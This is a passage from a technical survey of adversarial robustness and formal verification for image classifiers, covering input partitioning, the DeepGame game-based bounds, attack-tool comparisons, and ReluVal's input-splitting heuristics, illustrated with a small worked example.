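and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its gradient there is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), which supports only one cut, {1} against {2, 3, 4}. An analyst who insists on two equal parts has to pick a partner for x1 from three tied dimensions. The possible results are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Only the first keeps x3 and x4 together, and the gradient gives no reason to prefer it.

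Varying one dimension at a time over its full range lowers the margin by at most 0.25 for x1, 0.8 for x2, and 0 for x3 and x4. Separating the dimensions that score zero from the rest gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}. This partition is better because x3 and x4 reduce the margin only when both rise, and a test of {3, 4} can raise both.

This result is partly luck. The score puts x3 and x4 together because each is harmless alone, but it doesn't measure the harm they do together. If x3 also had a large effect of its own, the same procedure could put it in the top part without x4. Ranking single dimensions groups those with similar scores, which may not be the ones that interact.

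### Partitions that ignore the classifier

An analyst can also partition a picture by its visible content, without computing sensitivity scores. SIFT, which Wicker and colleagues used to guide their search, detects spots that are darker or lighter than their surroundings at several scales. Each spot, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which measures how distinct it is.

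Keypoints alone do not form a partition, since many pixels may belong to none of them. Wicker and colleagues therefore place a Gaussian over each keypoint, with a width that matches the keypoint's size, and weight it by the keypoint's share of the total response strength. The combined distribution covers the whole image, but the Gaussians overlap, so a pixel can belong to several keypoints. This is fine for a search that draws pixels at random, but a partition needs one more step, such as assigning each pixel to the keypoint whose weighted Gaussian is highest there.

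The SIFT-guided search did well considering that SIFT used no information about the classifier. With a limit of one minute per picture, the search changed 14.1 dimensions on average to alter the label of a handwritten digit. Two versions of JSMA, the attack based on gradient saliency, changed 17 and 20. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 9 for the SIFT-guided search and 25 and 20 for JSMA. An optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner did better on digits, with an average of 8.5. The SIFT-guided search also ran the classifier many times to test its changes, so these results do not show that the keypoints themselves mark the most sensitive pixels.

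Superpixels are small connected regions of similar colour. SLIC, a common algorithm for computing them, starts from evenly spaced centres and repeatedly assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that best matches it in colour and position. Every pixel ends up with exactly one label, so the superpixels already form a partition. The user chooses the approximate number of regions, which are fairly even in size.

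Connected regions suit the study of stickers, patches of dirt and shadows, which all affect neighbouring pixels. They probably also keep more interacting pixels together, because the early layers of most image classifiers combine neighbouring pixels. But one region may mix a few decisive pixels with many irrelevant ones. A saliency-guided partition concentrates the influential pixels in a few parts, which suits the study of attackers who can change any pixels in the digital file, but its parts may not correspond to any physical change to the scene.

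Comparing two classifiers is easier with a partition that depends only on the picture. If the sky is one part, we can measure its robustness in both classifiers. With saliency-guided partitions, part 1 may contain different pixels for each classifier, and even retraining the same network can move pixels from one part to another.

### Analysing only the top of the ranking

Leaving out the low-ranked dimensions saves much more time than analysing them in separate parts. *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks* (Smith, 2020) modifies DLV, a search tool by Huang and colleagues. DLV selects the dimensions whose values are furthest from the average of the input. Smith points out that this makes little sense when dimensions have different meanings. For example, the average of a house's price and its number of rooms is meaningless.

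His replacement, IntelliFeature, uses the training data:

1. Average all the training inputs of each class.
2. Find the class whose average is nearest to the input under test in L2 distance, leaving out the input's own class.
3. Subtract the input from that average.
4. Select the dimensions where the difference is largest.

Computing the ranking doesn't require gradients or running the network. The ranking assumes that the nearest wrong class is the easiest to reach and that the dimensions separating the input from that class matter most. The written description ranks differences by absolute value, but the pseudocode sorts the signed values, which would put pixels that need to become darker at the bottom.

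Smith compared the two selection rules in the same tool, using 20 pictures for the first row of the table and 50 for each other row. Times are averages in seconds, and confidence is the network's confidence in the wrong label.

| Pictures | Dimensions selected | Time, DLV | Time, IntelliFeature | L2 distance, DLV | L2 distance, IntelliFeature | Confidence, DLV | Confidence, IntelliFeature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
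| Digits | 5 | 39 | 43 | 7.68 | 6.71 | 34% | 51% |
| Digits | 10 | 689 | 620 | 7.75 | 5.85 | 44% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 852 | 694 | 6.11 | 5.80 | 47% | 45% |
| Traffic signs | 5 | 825 | 152 | 4.01 | 6.02 | 48% | 54% |

IntelliFeature was faster in three of the four comparisons, and more than five times as fast on traffic signs. But the adversarial examples it found there were further from the original pictures, so the faster search did not give a better estimate of the maximum safe radius. On digits, the number of dimensions affected search time more than the selection rule did. Going from five to ten dimensions multiplied the time by about 18 for DLV and 14 for IntelliFeature.

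Changing five pixels with values between 0 and 1 can produce an L2 distance of at most √5, or about 2.2. The larger distances here also suggest that either the search combined several sets of five pixels or the pixel values had a wider range.

The low-ranked dimensions can also receive simpler treatment instead of being left out. In a further experiment, Smith modified the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every dimension by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. His version does so only for the top-ranked dimensions and shifts the others up or down at random, so that repeated attacks on the same input give more varied results. On traffic signs, with 40% of the dimensions following the gradient, ranking by gradient size produced 63,958 adversarial examples in five minutes, compared with 2,969 for IntelliFeature's ranking and 1,366 for a random ranking.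 The gradient ranking also did best on digits and CIFAR-10.

The same gradient ranking, though good for choosing which dimensions to change, did badly when Smith used it to choose which dimension's range to divide. With it, the program found only 932 adversarial examples on traffic signs, compared with 98,568 when it chose dimensions at random and 113,822 when it always divided the widest range. Smith attributes this to the gradient repeatedly selecting the same few dimensions. Their ranges soon become too narrow for the attack, and the program falls back on testing random points.

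### Limiting what a solver has to consider

*Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (Sahoo, Venugopalan et al., 2020) applies the top-k idea to neurons instead of input dimensions. To find the smallest set of pixels that accounts for a decision, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The direct approach is to encode the whole network as constraints and have the solver find the fewest pixels that preserve the label when all others are set to zero. For a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, the solver succeeded on only 41 of 100 pictures. In a run with a limit of 60 minutes per picture, it solved 34, none of them a 0 or a 3.

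Their method, SMUG, computes integrated gradients for the neurons in the first layer and keeps the k neurons with the highest positive scores. The solver then looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps each of these neurons above a chosen fraction of its original activation. These constraints are linear and leave out all the later layers, which the ranking replaces. Ranking neurons rather than pixels also avoids giving black pixels a score of zero just because the baseline is black.

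For ImageNet photographs, Sahoo and colleagues set k to 3,000 and the fraction to 0, so each selected neuron only had to stay positive. They also made the solver keep or remove whole blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which reduced the number of yes-or-no choices per photograph from 50,176 to 3,136. Across 3,304 photographs, the resulting sets covered about 17% of the photograph on average. Without the solver, the set of all pixels that feed into the selected neurons covered 43%. Larger values of k gave larger sets and longer solving times.

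The solver's answer is exact for the reduced problem, which does not include the label. Neurons outside the top 3,000 can change freely when pixels are removed, and this might change the predicted class. Sahoo and colleagues tested the sets by cropping each photograph to a box around the selected pixels and running the classifier on the crop. Their score, which improves with smaller boxes and higher confidence, was about the same with and without the solver's minimisation. This supports the sets as explanations, but it does not guarantee that the selected pixels alone preserve the decision.

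### Why omitted dimensions rule out a proof

Let S be the set of dimensions that an analysis keeps. The search covers only inputs that match the original outside S. These inputs also belong to the full problem, so any adversarial example among them is genuine, even if the ranking is poor. But if the search finds none, even after testing every combination of values for the dimensions in S, there may still be adversarial examples that change an omitted dimension. A search of S can therefore give an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, but not a lower one.

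In the running example, an analyst who keeps only x1, the top dimension of the gradient ranking, can check it completely. The margin never falls below 0.05, so no value of x1 changes the decision. But raising x2 to 0.8 lowers the margin to −0.1. An analyst who uses the finite-change ranking with k = 2 keeps x2 and finds this failure, but still misses the larger fall to −1.2 when x3 and x4 both rise to 1.

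Smith accordingly recommends using dimension reduction to speed up a search, with a more complete verification method to fall back on. Another option is to bound the effect of the omitted dimensions. If the margin changes by at most Ki for each unit of change in dimension i, then moving every omitted dimension by up to δ lowers it by at most δ times the sum of their Ki. When only x1 is kept, the omitted dimensions have limits of 2, 3 and 3, so the margin is at least

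0.3 − 0.5δ − 8δ.

This stays positive for δ up to about 0.035, which proves that the decision holds for all changes up to that size. The guarantee is weak, since x2, x3 and x4 have no effect until δ exceeds 0.1. With hundreds of omitted pixels, the sum of the limits would usually be much larger, so the range of changes that could be proved safe would be smaller.

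## Measuring robustness part by part

Once every input dimension is assigned to a part, an analyst can measure how much each part can change before the classifier's output does. Wu and colleagues' tool, DeepGame, does this with a game in which one player picks a part and the other changes a dimension in it. If the players cooperate, the game approximates the maximum safe radius, which is the same under every partition. If they compete, it approximates feature robustness, which can change when the ranking changes.

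### A radius for each part

The maximum safe radius is the distance to the nearest adversarial example when any combination of dimensions may change. The radius of a single part is the same distance when only that part may change. Feature robustness is the largest of these single-part radii, which is the distance an attacker has to cover when a defender chooses which part may change.

Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, gives the example of a picture divided into sky, trees, cat and grass, and measures distance by the number of pixels changed. The nearest adversarial example changes two pixels. An attacker confined to one part must change three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass, so the two-pixel example must change pixels in more than one part. The maximum safe radius is 2 and feature robustness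 is 5.

An attacker who may change four pixels can flip the label by altering the sky, the trees or the cat alone. A defender can prevent this by confining the changes to the grass. With five pixels, the attacker can succeed in any part.

An adversarial example that changes only one part of a picture is also an adversarial example for the whole picture. The maximum safe radius is therefore never larger than the smallest part radius, which is never larger than feature robustness. If a search covers only inputs within distance d and a part has no adversarial example there, we know only that the part's radius exceeds d. Wu and colleagues record this radius as d + ε, where ε is a small positive number, to distinguish the part from one whose nearest adversarial example lies exactly at d.

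### How the game works

Before the game starts, the analyst fixes the partition, a step size τ and a search radius d. Each turn has two moves:

1. Player I picks a part.
2. Player II picks one dimension in that part and raises or lowers it by τ, without leaving the range from 0 to 1.

The game ends when the label changes or the input's distance from the original exceeds d. The game's value is this distance at the end. Player II always tries to keep it small. Player I does the same in the cooperative game, but tries to make it large in the competitive one.

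The running example has the margin

g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5)

and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose the parts are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the distance is L-infinity and τ is 0.12. In the cooperative game, Player I picks {1, 2} three times. Player II raises x2 twice, to 0.74, which brings the margin down to 0.02, and then lowers x1 once, to 0.38, which brings it to −0.04. The final distance is 0.24. No combination of single steps changes the decision at distance 0.12, so 0.24 is the value of the game.

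In the competitive game, Player I picks {3, 4} every time. Player II has to raise both x3 and x4 three times, to 0.86, before the margin turns negative, so the value is 0.36. The exact radii of the two parts are 0.2 and 0.3. The game overshoots both because it moves in steps of 0.12.

Player I may pick a different part on each turn. Describing feature robustness as the largest part radius leaves this out. In Wu and colleagues' formal definition, Player II can make a change of any size within the chosen part in a single move. Player I then gains nothing by switching, because Player II can go straight to the nearest adversarial example in the first part picked. If Player II can change only one dimension by one step at a time, switching may leave unfinished changes in several parts and force a longer route to an adversarial example. The experiments avoid this by computing bounds for each part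 separately and taking the largest.

Wu's thesis also applies the game to video, where the parts are optical flows (the patterns of movement between two frames) instead of sets of pixels. Player I picks a flow and Player II modifies it.

### From a grid to a guarantee

The game reaches only inputs on a grid, where each dimension differs from the original input by a whole multiple of τ. Wu and colleagues call the distance to the nearest adversarial example on this grid the finite maximum safe radius (FMSR). The FMSR is never smaller than the true maximum safe radius, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on or off the grid.

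To limit how much larger FMSR can be, they surround each grid input with a ball, large enough that the balls together leave no gaps. The radius of each ball is ½·d(k, τ), where k is the type of distance and d(k, τ) is the grid width. With n input dimensions, the width is

- n·τ for L1, the sum of the changes in all dimensions,
- √n·τ for L2,
- τ for L-infinity.

The nearest adversarial example must lie in the ball of some grid input z, at most ½·d(k, τ) away from it. If z is also misclassified, then FMSR is at most the distance from the original to z, which gives

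FMSR − ½·d(k, τ) ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ FMSR.

The same argument gives the same error bound for feature robustness.

The argument needs z to be misclassified whenever its ball contains an adversarial example. Wu and colleagues ensure this with Lipschitz constants. Let L be the constant for the score of the class predicted at z, and L′ the constant for a rival's score. Moving a distance of ½·d(k, τ) away from z lowers the first score by at most L·½·d(k, τ) and raises the second by at most L′·½·d(k, τ). The label in the ball therefore cannot change if

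d(k, τ) ≤ 2 × margin at z / (L + L′),

where L′ belongs to the rival with the largest constant. This has to hold at every grid input within the search radius.

The condition can require very small steps. Suppose a digit classifier has L = L′ = 10 under L2 and the margin at some grid input is 0.5. For 784 dimensions the condition is 28τ ≤ 0.05, so τ can be at most about 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level greyscale picture.

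If the step is too large, the error bound can be wrong. In the running example with L-infinity and τ = 0.15, no grid input at distance 0.15 changes the decision, but one at distance 0.3 does, so FMSR is 0.3. Subtracting half the grid width gives a lower bound of 0.225, which is above the true maximum safe radius of 0.2.

Under L1 and L2, the condition also cannot hold at every grid input if any of them is adversarial. A path of single steps leads from the original grid input to the adversarial one, so two neighbours on the path, τ apart, must have different labels. Under L2, the condition implies that each neighbour's label holds throughout a ball of radius ½·√n·τ around it. With two or more dimensions these balls overlap, and any input in the overlap would need both labels, which is impossible.

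The condition is therefore used to prove that a region contains no adversarial examples, not to measure the error after the search finds one. If every grid input within distance r keeps the original label and satisfies the condition, then r is a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. For any r below the maximum safe radius, a small enough grid step makes this proof possible, because the margin stays above some positive number throughout the ball of radius r.

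In the running example, the Lipschitz constant of the margin under L-infinity is 0.5 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.5, which replaces L + L′. The true radius is 0.2. We can prove a radius of 0.16 with a grid step of 0.02, and 0.18 with a step of 0.01. But the smaller step raises the number of grid inputs to check from 17^4 = 83,521 to 37^4 = 1,874,161, even with only four dimensions.

Computing a tight Lipschitz constant for a large network is difficult. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that some constant exists and choose a step size, so their guarantee holds only if the step is small enough.

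### Upper bounds from random play

The game tree is far too large to explore completely, so DeepGame computes an upper and a lower bound on the game's value and tries to bring them together. The upper bounds come from Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. It keeps a partial tree of moves, starting from the original input, and repeats four steps:

1. Selection: walk down the partial tree to a position with no recorded continuations.
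2. Expansion: add the possible next moves from that position to the tree.
3. Simulation: from each new position, play at random until the game ends.
4. Backpropagation: pass the final distance back up the tree, updating the statistics of every position along the way.

In the selection step, each possible move gets the weight

d × (visits to the move) / (total of the final distances reached through it) + √(2·ln(visits to the current position) / visits to the move),

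and the search picks a move at random with probability proportional to its weight. The first term is the search radius divided by the average final distance, so it favours moves that have led to nearby endings. The second favours moves with few visits so far.

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. Feature robustness is the largest of the parts' safe radii. An adversarial example in one part bounds only that part's radius, so the search has to find one in every part before it has an upper bound on feature robustness.

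The search converges to the game's exact value if it explores the whole tree, but this can take too long. In practice, the analyst stops it after a time limit or a set number of rounds without improvement.

### Lower bounds from systematic search

A lower bound on the maximum safe radius requires ruling out every nearby adversarial example, so random play is no use. DeepGame instead uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. At each stage A* expands the position with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go. Here the second estimate is

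margin at the current input / (L + L′).

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining distance. This one is admissible because the margin cannot reach zero in a shorter distance than the Lipschitz constants allow. At the original input of the running example, it gives 0.3/8.5, or about 0.035. If the analyst uses a Lipschitz constant that is too small, the heuristic can overestimate the distance and the guarantee fails.

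The tree grows one level per step. Once A* has explored every position up to some depth without finding an adversarial example, the distance at that depth becomes the new lower bound. A digit has up to 1,568 possible first moves (784 dimensions, each up or down) and about 2.5 million ordered pairs of moves, so the lower bound rises slowly.

Wu and colleagues treat all positions at one depth as equally far from the original, which is true only under L1 and only when no step undoes another. Under L2, two steps in the same dimension give a distance of 2τ, while one step in each of two dimensions gives about 1.4τ. A complete search to depth h therefore rules out adversarial grid inputs only at L2 distances below √(h + 1)·τ. Distances in different dimensions also do not add up under L2 or L-infinity, so the estimated total can be too high even when the estimate of the remaining distance is admissible.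 For these distances, a dependable lower bound requires checking every grid input within the claimed radius.

In the competitive game, DeepGame replaces A* with alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the largest distance that Player I can already force, and beta is the smallest distance at which Player II has found an adversarial example for the part being examined. Once beta is no larger than alpha, Player I has no reason to choose that part, so the search skips the rest of it.

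Suppose the search has shown that {3, 4} in the running example withstands changes of up to 0.3. It then examines {1, 2} and finds an adversarial example at 0.24. The exact radius of {1, 2} is smaller than 0.24, but the search can skip computing it because it would not affect feature robustness. If the search had started with {1, 2}, it could not have skipped this computation, so the order in which it examines the parts affects its running time.

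### What the 2018 experiments found

Wu and colleagues first ran the cooperative game on a handwritten 4 with a saliency-guided partition. After a few iterations, the L2 upper bound was 2.84, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound was 0.012, equivalent to changing one pixel by three brightness levels or nine pixels by one level each.

The true radius could therefore lie anywhere between the lower bound and an upper bound more than 200 times as large. Wu and colleagues do not report the step size or the Lipschitz constants for this run, so readers cannot check whether the grid condition held. The upper bound does not depend on that condition because it comes with an actual adversarial image.

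Each round of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes. The A* rounds also took minutes at first but could take hours as the tree grew.

The competitive game used the CIFAR-10 ship, split into ten parts. Parts 1, 2 and 3 each fail after a change to one dimension. No dimension can move by more than 1, so the maximum safe radius of the ship is at most 1 under L2. The ranking largely explains this result, because it gives the top parts dimensions that can greatly reduce confidence on their own.

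The upper bound on the ship's feature robustness fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 over three rounds. The part with the highest upper bound also changed, from part 4 to part 8 to part 9. Each bound is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, so the most robust part is still uncertain. However, every part has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.75.

The lower bounds for the ship are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues write that after three rounds at least one part is robust at a distance of 0.48. A few sentences later, they write that the lower bound for part 4 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 after three rounds. If part 4 withstands changes of up to 0.56, then feature robustness is at least 0.56, not 0.48. Wu repeats all three numbers in the thesis without reconciling them. The cautious lower bound is 0.42, the only value that all the statements support, so feature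 robustness is between 0.42 and 1.75.

In each of parts 1 to 5 of the "speed limit 70" sign, changing a single pixel was enough to alter the label. Part 1 was fragile at L1 distances above 0.79. Wu and colleagues report that Player I won this game because Monte Carlo tree search found at least one robust part. But random play can miss adversarial examples unless it covers the whole tree, so the result is better read as showing that at least one part resisted the attack within the search radius.

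Wu and colleagues also measured how the bounds change with the number of dimensions. They divided the handwritten 4 into ten parts and allowed changes in the two smallest, then added the remaining parts one at a time, from smallest to largest. Each run had the same budget of 10 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as they added parts. Adding dimensions can reduce the true radius, but the radius is still a single value, so the wider gap reflects a search that covers a smaller fraction of a larger tree.

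Part size had a similar effect on running time in the competitive game. Small parts took seconds to minutes per round, and large ones could take hours. With a small enough search radius, the computation always finished within minutes.

### Counting changed pixels

Wu and colleagues also use DeepGame as an attack tool by multiplying the A* heuristic by a constant, which makes the search favour positions that seem close to a change of label. The search then finds adversarial examples faster, but it no longer gives lower bounds because the heuristic may overestimate the remaining distance.

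They compared DeepGame with five other attack tools on digits and CIFAR-10, using only pictures that the network had classified correctly and allowing ten minutes for each. SafeCV is the SIFT-guided tool by Wicker and colleagues, and C&W is the attack by Carlini and Wagner. The table gives the mean number of changed pixels, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the mean time in seconds.

| Tool | Digits: pixels changed | Digits: time | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: time |
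|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 (2.48) | 4.06 | 2.86 (1.97) | 5.12 |
| C&W | 7.07 (4.91) | 17.06 | 3.52 (2.67) | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 (6.15) | 0.17 | 2.62 (2.55) | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 (5.34) | 180.79 | 3.52 (2.23) | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 (17.77) | 12.37 | 9.19 (9.42) | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 (22.07) | 3.16 | 19.61 (20.94) | 0.79 |

DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on digits and the second fewest on CIFAR-10, slightly more than L0-TRE. L0-TRE was more than twenty times as fast as DeepGame on both. The times are only roughly comparable, though, because Wu's thesis lists two software environments running on different processors and graphics cards.

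The averages also depend on the network and the settings. SafeCV's average for digits in this table is about twice the 14.1 that Wicker and colleagues reported.

All the DeepGame results in the table use the saliency-guided partition. Without a run that uses a random partition, the table cannot show how much the ranking contributed. In Wu and colleagues' description of A*, each expansion generates a step up and a step down for every dimension in every part, so it produces the same new inputs under any partition. DeepGame's low pixel counts may be due more to the search than to the partition.

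Tests with SafeCV, in which the game first appeared, had already shown how quickly such a search can find failures. Wicker and colleagues used it to test the traffic-light network, which won a competition run by the dashboard-camera company Nexar. Wu and colleagues also report the results. SafeCV processed 1,000 pictures in about five minutes. In a further test of the 500 pictures that the network had not labelled green, the search turned every label to green, with an average of 3.23 changes per picture. People could classify the pictures easily, yet changing one pixel was enough to change the network's label for some of them.

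DeepGame's grid guarantee does not cover L0, because changing a single pixel can alter the output greatly, but L0-TRE, by Ruan and colleagues, provides lower bounds for L0. It tests every set of t dimensions, so it needs no partition. If no set can change the label, the maximum safe radius is at least t. The tool also changes the most sensitive sets one after another until the label flips, which gives an upper bound. Wu reports that, on a small network for reduced-size digits, the two bounds met within a few rounds for most of 5,300 test pictures.

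### What changes with the partition

The definition of the maximum safe radius does not involve parts. In the cooperative game, Player I can pick any part on any turn, so every grid input is reachable under every partition. A poor ranking therefore cannot invalidate a bound on this radius.

A poor ranking can still slow the search. In Monte Carlo tree search, Player I increasingly picks the parts that have led to nearby adversarial examples. If the influential dimensions are concentrated in one part, this quickly directs the search towards them. If they are spread evenly over ten parts, all the parts look about equally promising, so choosing between them does little to guide the search. The upper bound may then still be high when time runs out.

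Unlike the maximum safe radius, feature robustness is defined in terms of a partition. The running example has an L-infinity maximum safe radius of 0.2, whatever the partition. At that distance, lowering x1 to 0.3 reduces the margin by 0.1 and raising x2 to 0.7 reduces it by 0.2, which together eliminate the full margin of 0.3. The parts have the following radii.

| Partition | Radius of each part | Feature robustness |
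|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.2; 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | none; 0.25 | no limit |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | none; 0.25 | no limit |
| {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} | none; 0.25; none; none | no limit |

"None" means that no change confined to the part alters the decision.

The finite-change score gives the partition {1, 2} and {3, 4}. In the second part, x3 and x4 must each rise by 0.25 before they have any effect, and the margin reaches zero when both have risen by 0.3. The gradient gives {1} and {2, 3, 4}. The part it ranks as most influential, {1}, never changes the decision because the margin stays at 0.05 or more for every value of x1. The part it ranks as uninfluential, {2, 3, 4}, changes the decision when x2 alone changes by 0.25.

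For the same classifier and input, one saliency map gives a feature robustness of 0.3 and another gives no limit. Both are correct, the first if a defender can confine an attacker to x3 and x4, and the second if the defender can confine the attacker to x1. An analyst who reports the number without the partition doesn't tell readers which defence it depends on.

The number of parts matters as well as the ranking. When two parts are merged, an attacker can still make any change that was possible in either, so the merged part's radius is at most the smaller of the two. Feature robustness therefore equals the maximum safe radius when there is a single part, and splitting the input further can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If each dimension is its own part, a single dimension with no effect on the classification makes feature robustness unbounded, so a high value may reflect a fine partition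 rather than a robust classifier.

The smallest part radius also can't safely replace the maximum safe radius. Wu notes that if the least robust part tolerates a certain amount of change, so does every other part, but this holds only when one part changes at a time. In the gradient's partition, the smallest radius is 0.25, so neither lowering x1 by 0.22 nor raising x2 by 0.22 alters the decision by itself. Making both changes together brings the margin to −0.05, which does alter the decision.

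Classifiers are easier to compare by maximum safe radius. Wu used it to compare seven digit networks on 1,000 test pictures, measuring distance as the number of changed pixels. The most accurate network, at 99.41%, was less robust than one with 97.95% accuracy. Feature robustness with saliency-guided parts would not have allowed such a direct comparison, because each network would have had its own partition.

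## Choosing which dimension's range to split in verification

If a formal verifier cannot reach a result for a whole range of inputs, it can split the range of one input dimension in half and check each half separately. Sensitivity scores help determine which dimension to split.

### How input splitting works

A box is a set of inputs in which each dimension has its own range. The inputs within L-infinity distance 0.32 of an original input, for example, form a box. To prove that a decision holds throughout a box, input splitting goes through these steps:

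1. Compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the box.
2. If the bound is positive, the decision holds in the whole box, which needs no further work.
3. If not, run the classifier on a few inputs in the box, such as the midpoint. A negative margin at any of them is a counterexample and ends the search.
4. Otherwise, choose a dimension, cut its range in half, and repeat from step 1 for both halves.

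*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that uses this procedure. Its example is a tiny network that takes a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. One neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20.

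Interval arithmetic uses only the endpoints of ranges. It bounds the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so it bounds the output between 0 and 22. The output can't reach 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only when both inputs are at their highest and the second falls to 5 only when both are at their lowest. Splitting the range of y at 3 gives output ranges of 2 to 16 and 6 to 20, which completes the proof. Splitting the range of x at 5 instead gives 1 to 20 and 2 to 21, so the second half still has to be proved.

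ReluVal avoids much of this error by storing each neuron as a formula in the inputs. Here the formulas combine to x + 2y, which gives the exact range of 6 to 16 without any cuts. But when a ReLU may be either on or off within the box, ReluVal has to replace part of the formula with a constant, which makes the bounds loose again. This happens with fewer ReLUs when the boxes are smaller.

### Why the choice affects only the cost

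A bad choice of dimension cannot produce a false proof, because the two halves of a box together contain every input in it. The proof depends only on the bounds being valid. Rounding errors can make them invalid, so ReluVal always rounds its bounds outwards. Wang and colleagues found that some of the adversarial examples reported by Reluplex, an earlier verifier, were caused by rounding errors.

They also prove that enough splitting makes the bounds as tight as desired. If the verifier cuts every dimension into N equal pieces, the computed output range is too wide by at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a Lipschitz constant for the bound computation. With n dimensions this takes N^n boxes, or 100,000 for five dimensions and ten pieces each. A good rule for choosing which dimension to split reduces the number of boxes by leaving a dimension uncut wherever it makes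 little difference.

The convergence proof assumes that every dimension gets split, so verification may run forever if the rule always skips a necessary dimension. The proof also assumes that a smaller box never gets looser bounds. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, points out that the second assumption is false for DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related and widely used methods for computing linear bounds, although repeated splits do tighten their bounds in practice.

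### The widest range and the smear value

The simplest sensible rule is to split the widest range. It requires no extra computation, but it uses no information about the network, so it will split a wide range even when that dimension has no effect on the output.

ReluVal instead uses the smear value, a quantity from older work on interval methods:

smear value of dimension i = (upper limit on |∂g/∂xi| over the box) × (width of the range of xi).

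If the network has several outputs, the largest product is used. ReluVal computes the bounds on the gradient with a backward pass that uses ranges instead of single numbers. A ReLU that is off throughout the box has slope 0, one that is on throughout has slope 1, and one that could be either can have any slope from 0 to 1.

The running example has the margin

g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5)

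and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In the box of half-width 0.32, each dimension runs from 0.18 to 0.82, a width of 0.64. Both ReLUs are undecided.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the midpoint | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on the size of the gradient over the box | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Smear value | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

ReluVal's formula therefore splits x3 or x4 first. Both have zero gradient at the midpoint, but the gradient limits cover every input in the box, including those where x3 + x4 exceeds 1.5. The published pseudocode, however, multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient's range without taking absolute values. Followed literally, it would choose x1, because the gradients for the other three dimensions are never positive.

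Because the formula includes width, each cut halves the dimension's smear value unless the gradient limit changes, so other dimensions get split too. Without the width, a rule can keep dividing the same few ranges, as Smith's gradient rule did.

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which each have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Compared with cutting dimensions in a fixed order, choosing them by smear value reduced the average number of successive cuts by 11% and running time by up to 96%. Slightly fewer successive cuts can save a lot of time because each further round of cuts can double the number of boxes.

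ReluVal also uses the gradient limits to avoid some splits. If the gradient for a dimension keeps the same sign throughout the box, the lowest margin must lie at one end of that dimension's range, so ReluVal checks the two ends instead of splitting the range. This reduced running time by about 17%. With all its improvements, ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex.

### Predicting the effect of a cut

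A large smear value does not guarantee that a cut will help. In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) object that the gradient limit can be very loose, and that even when some input reaches it, the region where this happens may be tiny. They argue that undecided ReLUs make the bounds loose, so a rule should consider how a cut affects those ReLUs.

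The most direct approach is to try every possible cut. Smart branching, a rule by Bunel and colleagues that Durand reviews, does this by computing quick bounds for the resulting boxes and comparing them. With n dimensions, this takes 2n bound computations for each cut made. Durand notes that the rule is useful mainly when the verifier then analyses the chosen boxes with a slower, more precise method.

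Rubies-Royo and colleagues estimate the effects without trying the cuts. Their verifier bounds each neuron by solving a linear program, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints. The solver also returns shadow prices, an economist's term for the rate at which the optimal value changes when a constraint moves. Halving a range moves one of the constraints on the input, so the shadow prices help predict the new lower bound l and upper bound u of every neuron. The rule then computes

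L = the sum of u × |l| over all neurons that would still be undecided

and makes the cut with the smallest L. If L is zero, every ReLU is decided and the bounds are exact.

In the running example, the first ReLU's input ranges from −0.42 to 0.22, and the second's from −1.14 to 0.14. Multiplying the absolute values of each pair of bounds gives 0.092 and 0.160. Lowering x3's upper bound to 0.5 switches off the second ReLU and leaves L = 0.092. Lowering x2's upper bound to 0.5 instead switches off the first and leaves L = 0.160. The rule therefore selects x3 or x4 to split, as the smear value does, but for a different reason.

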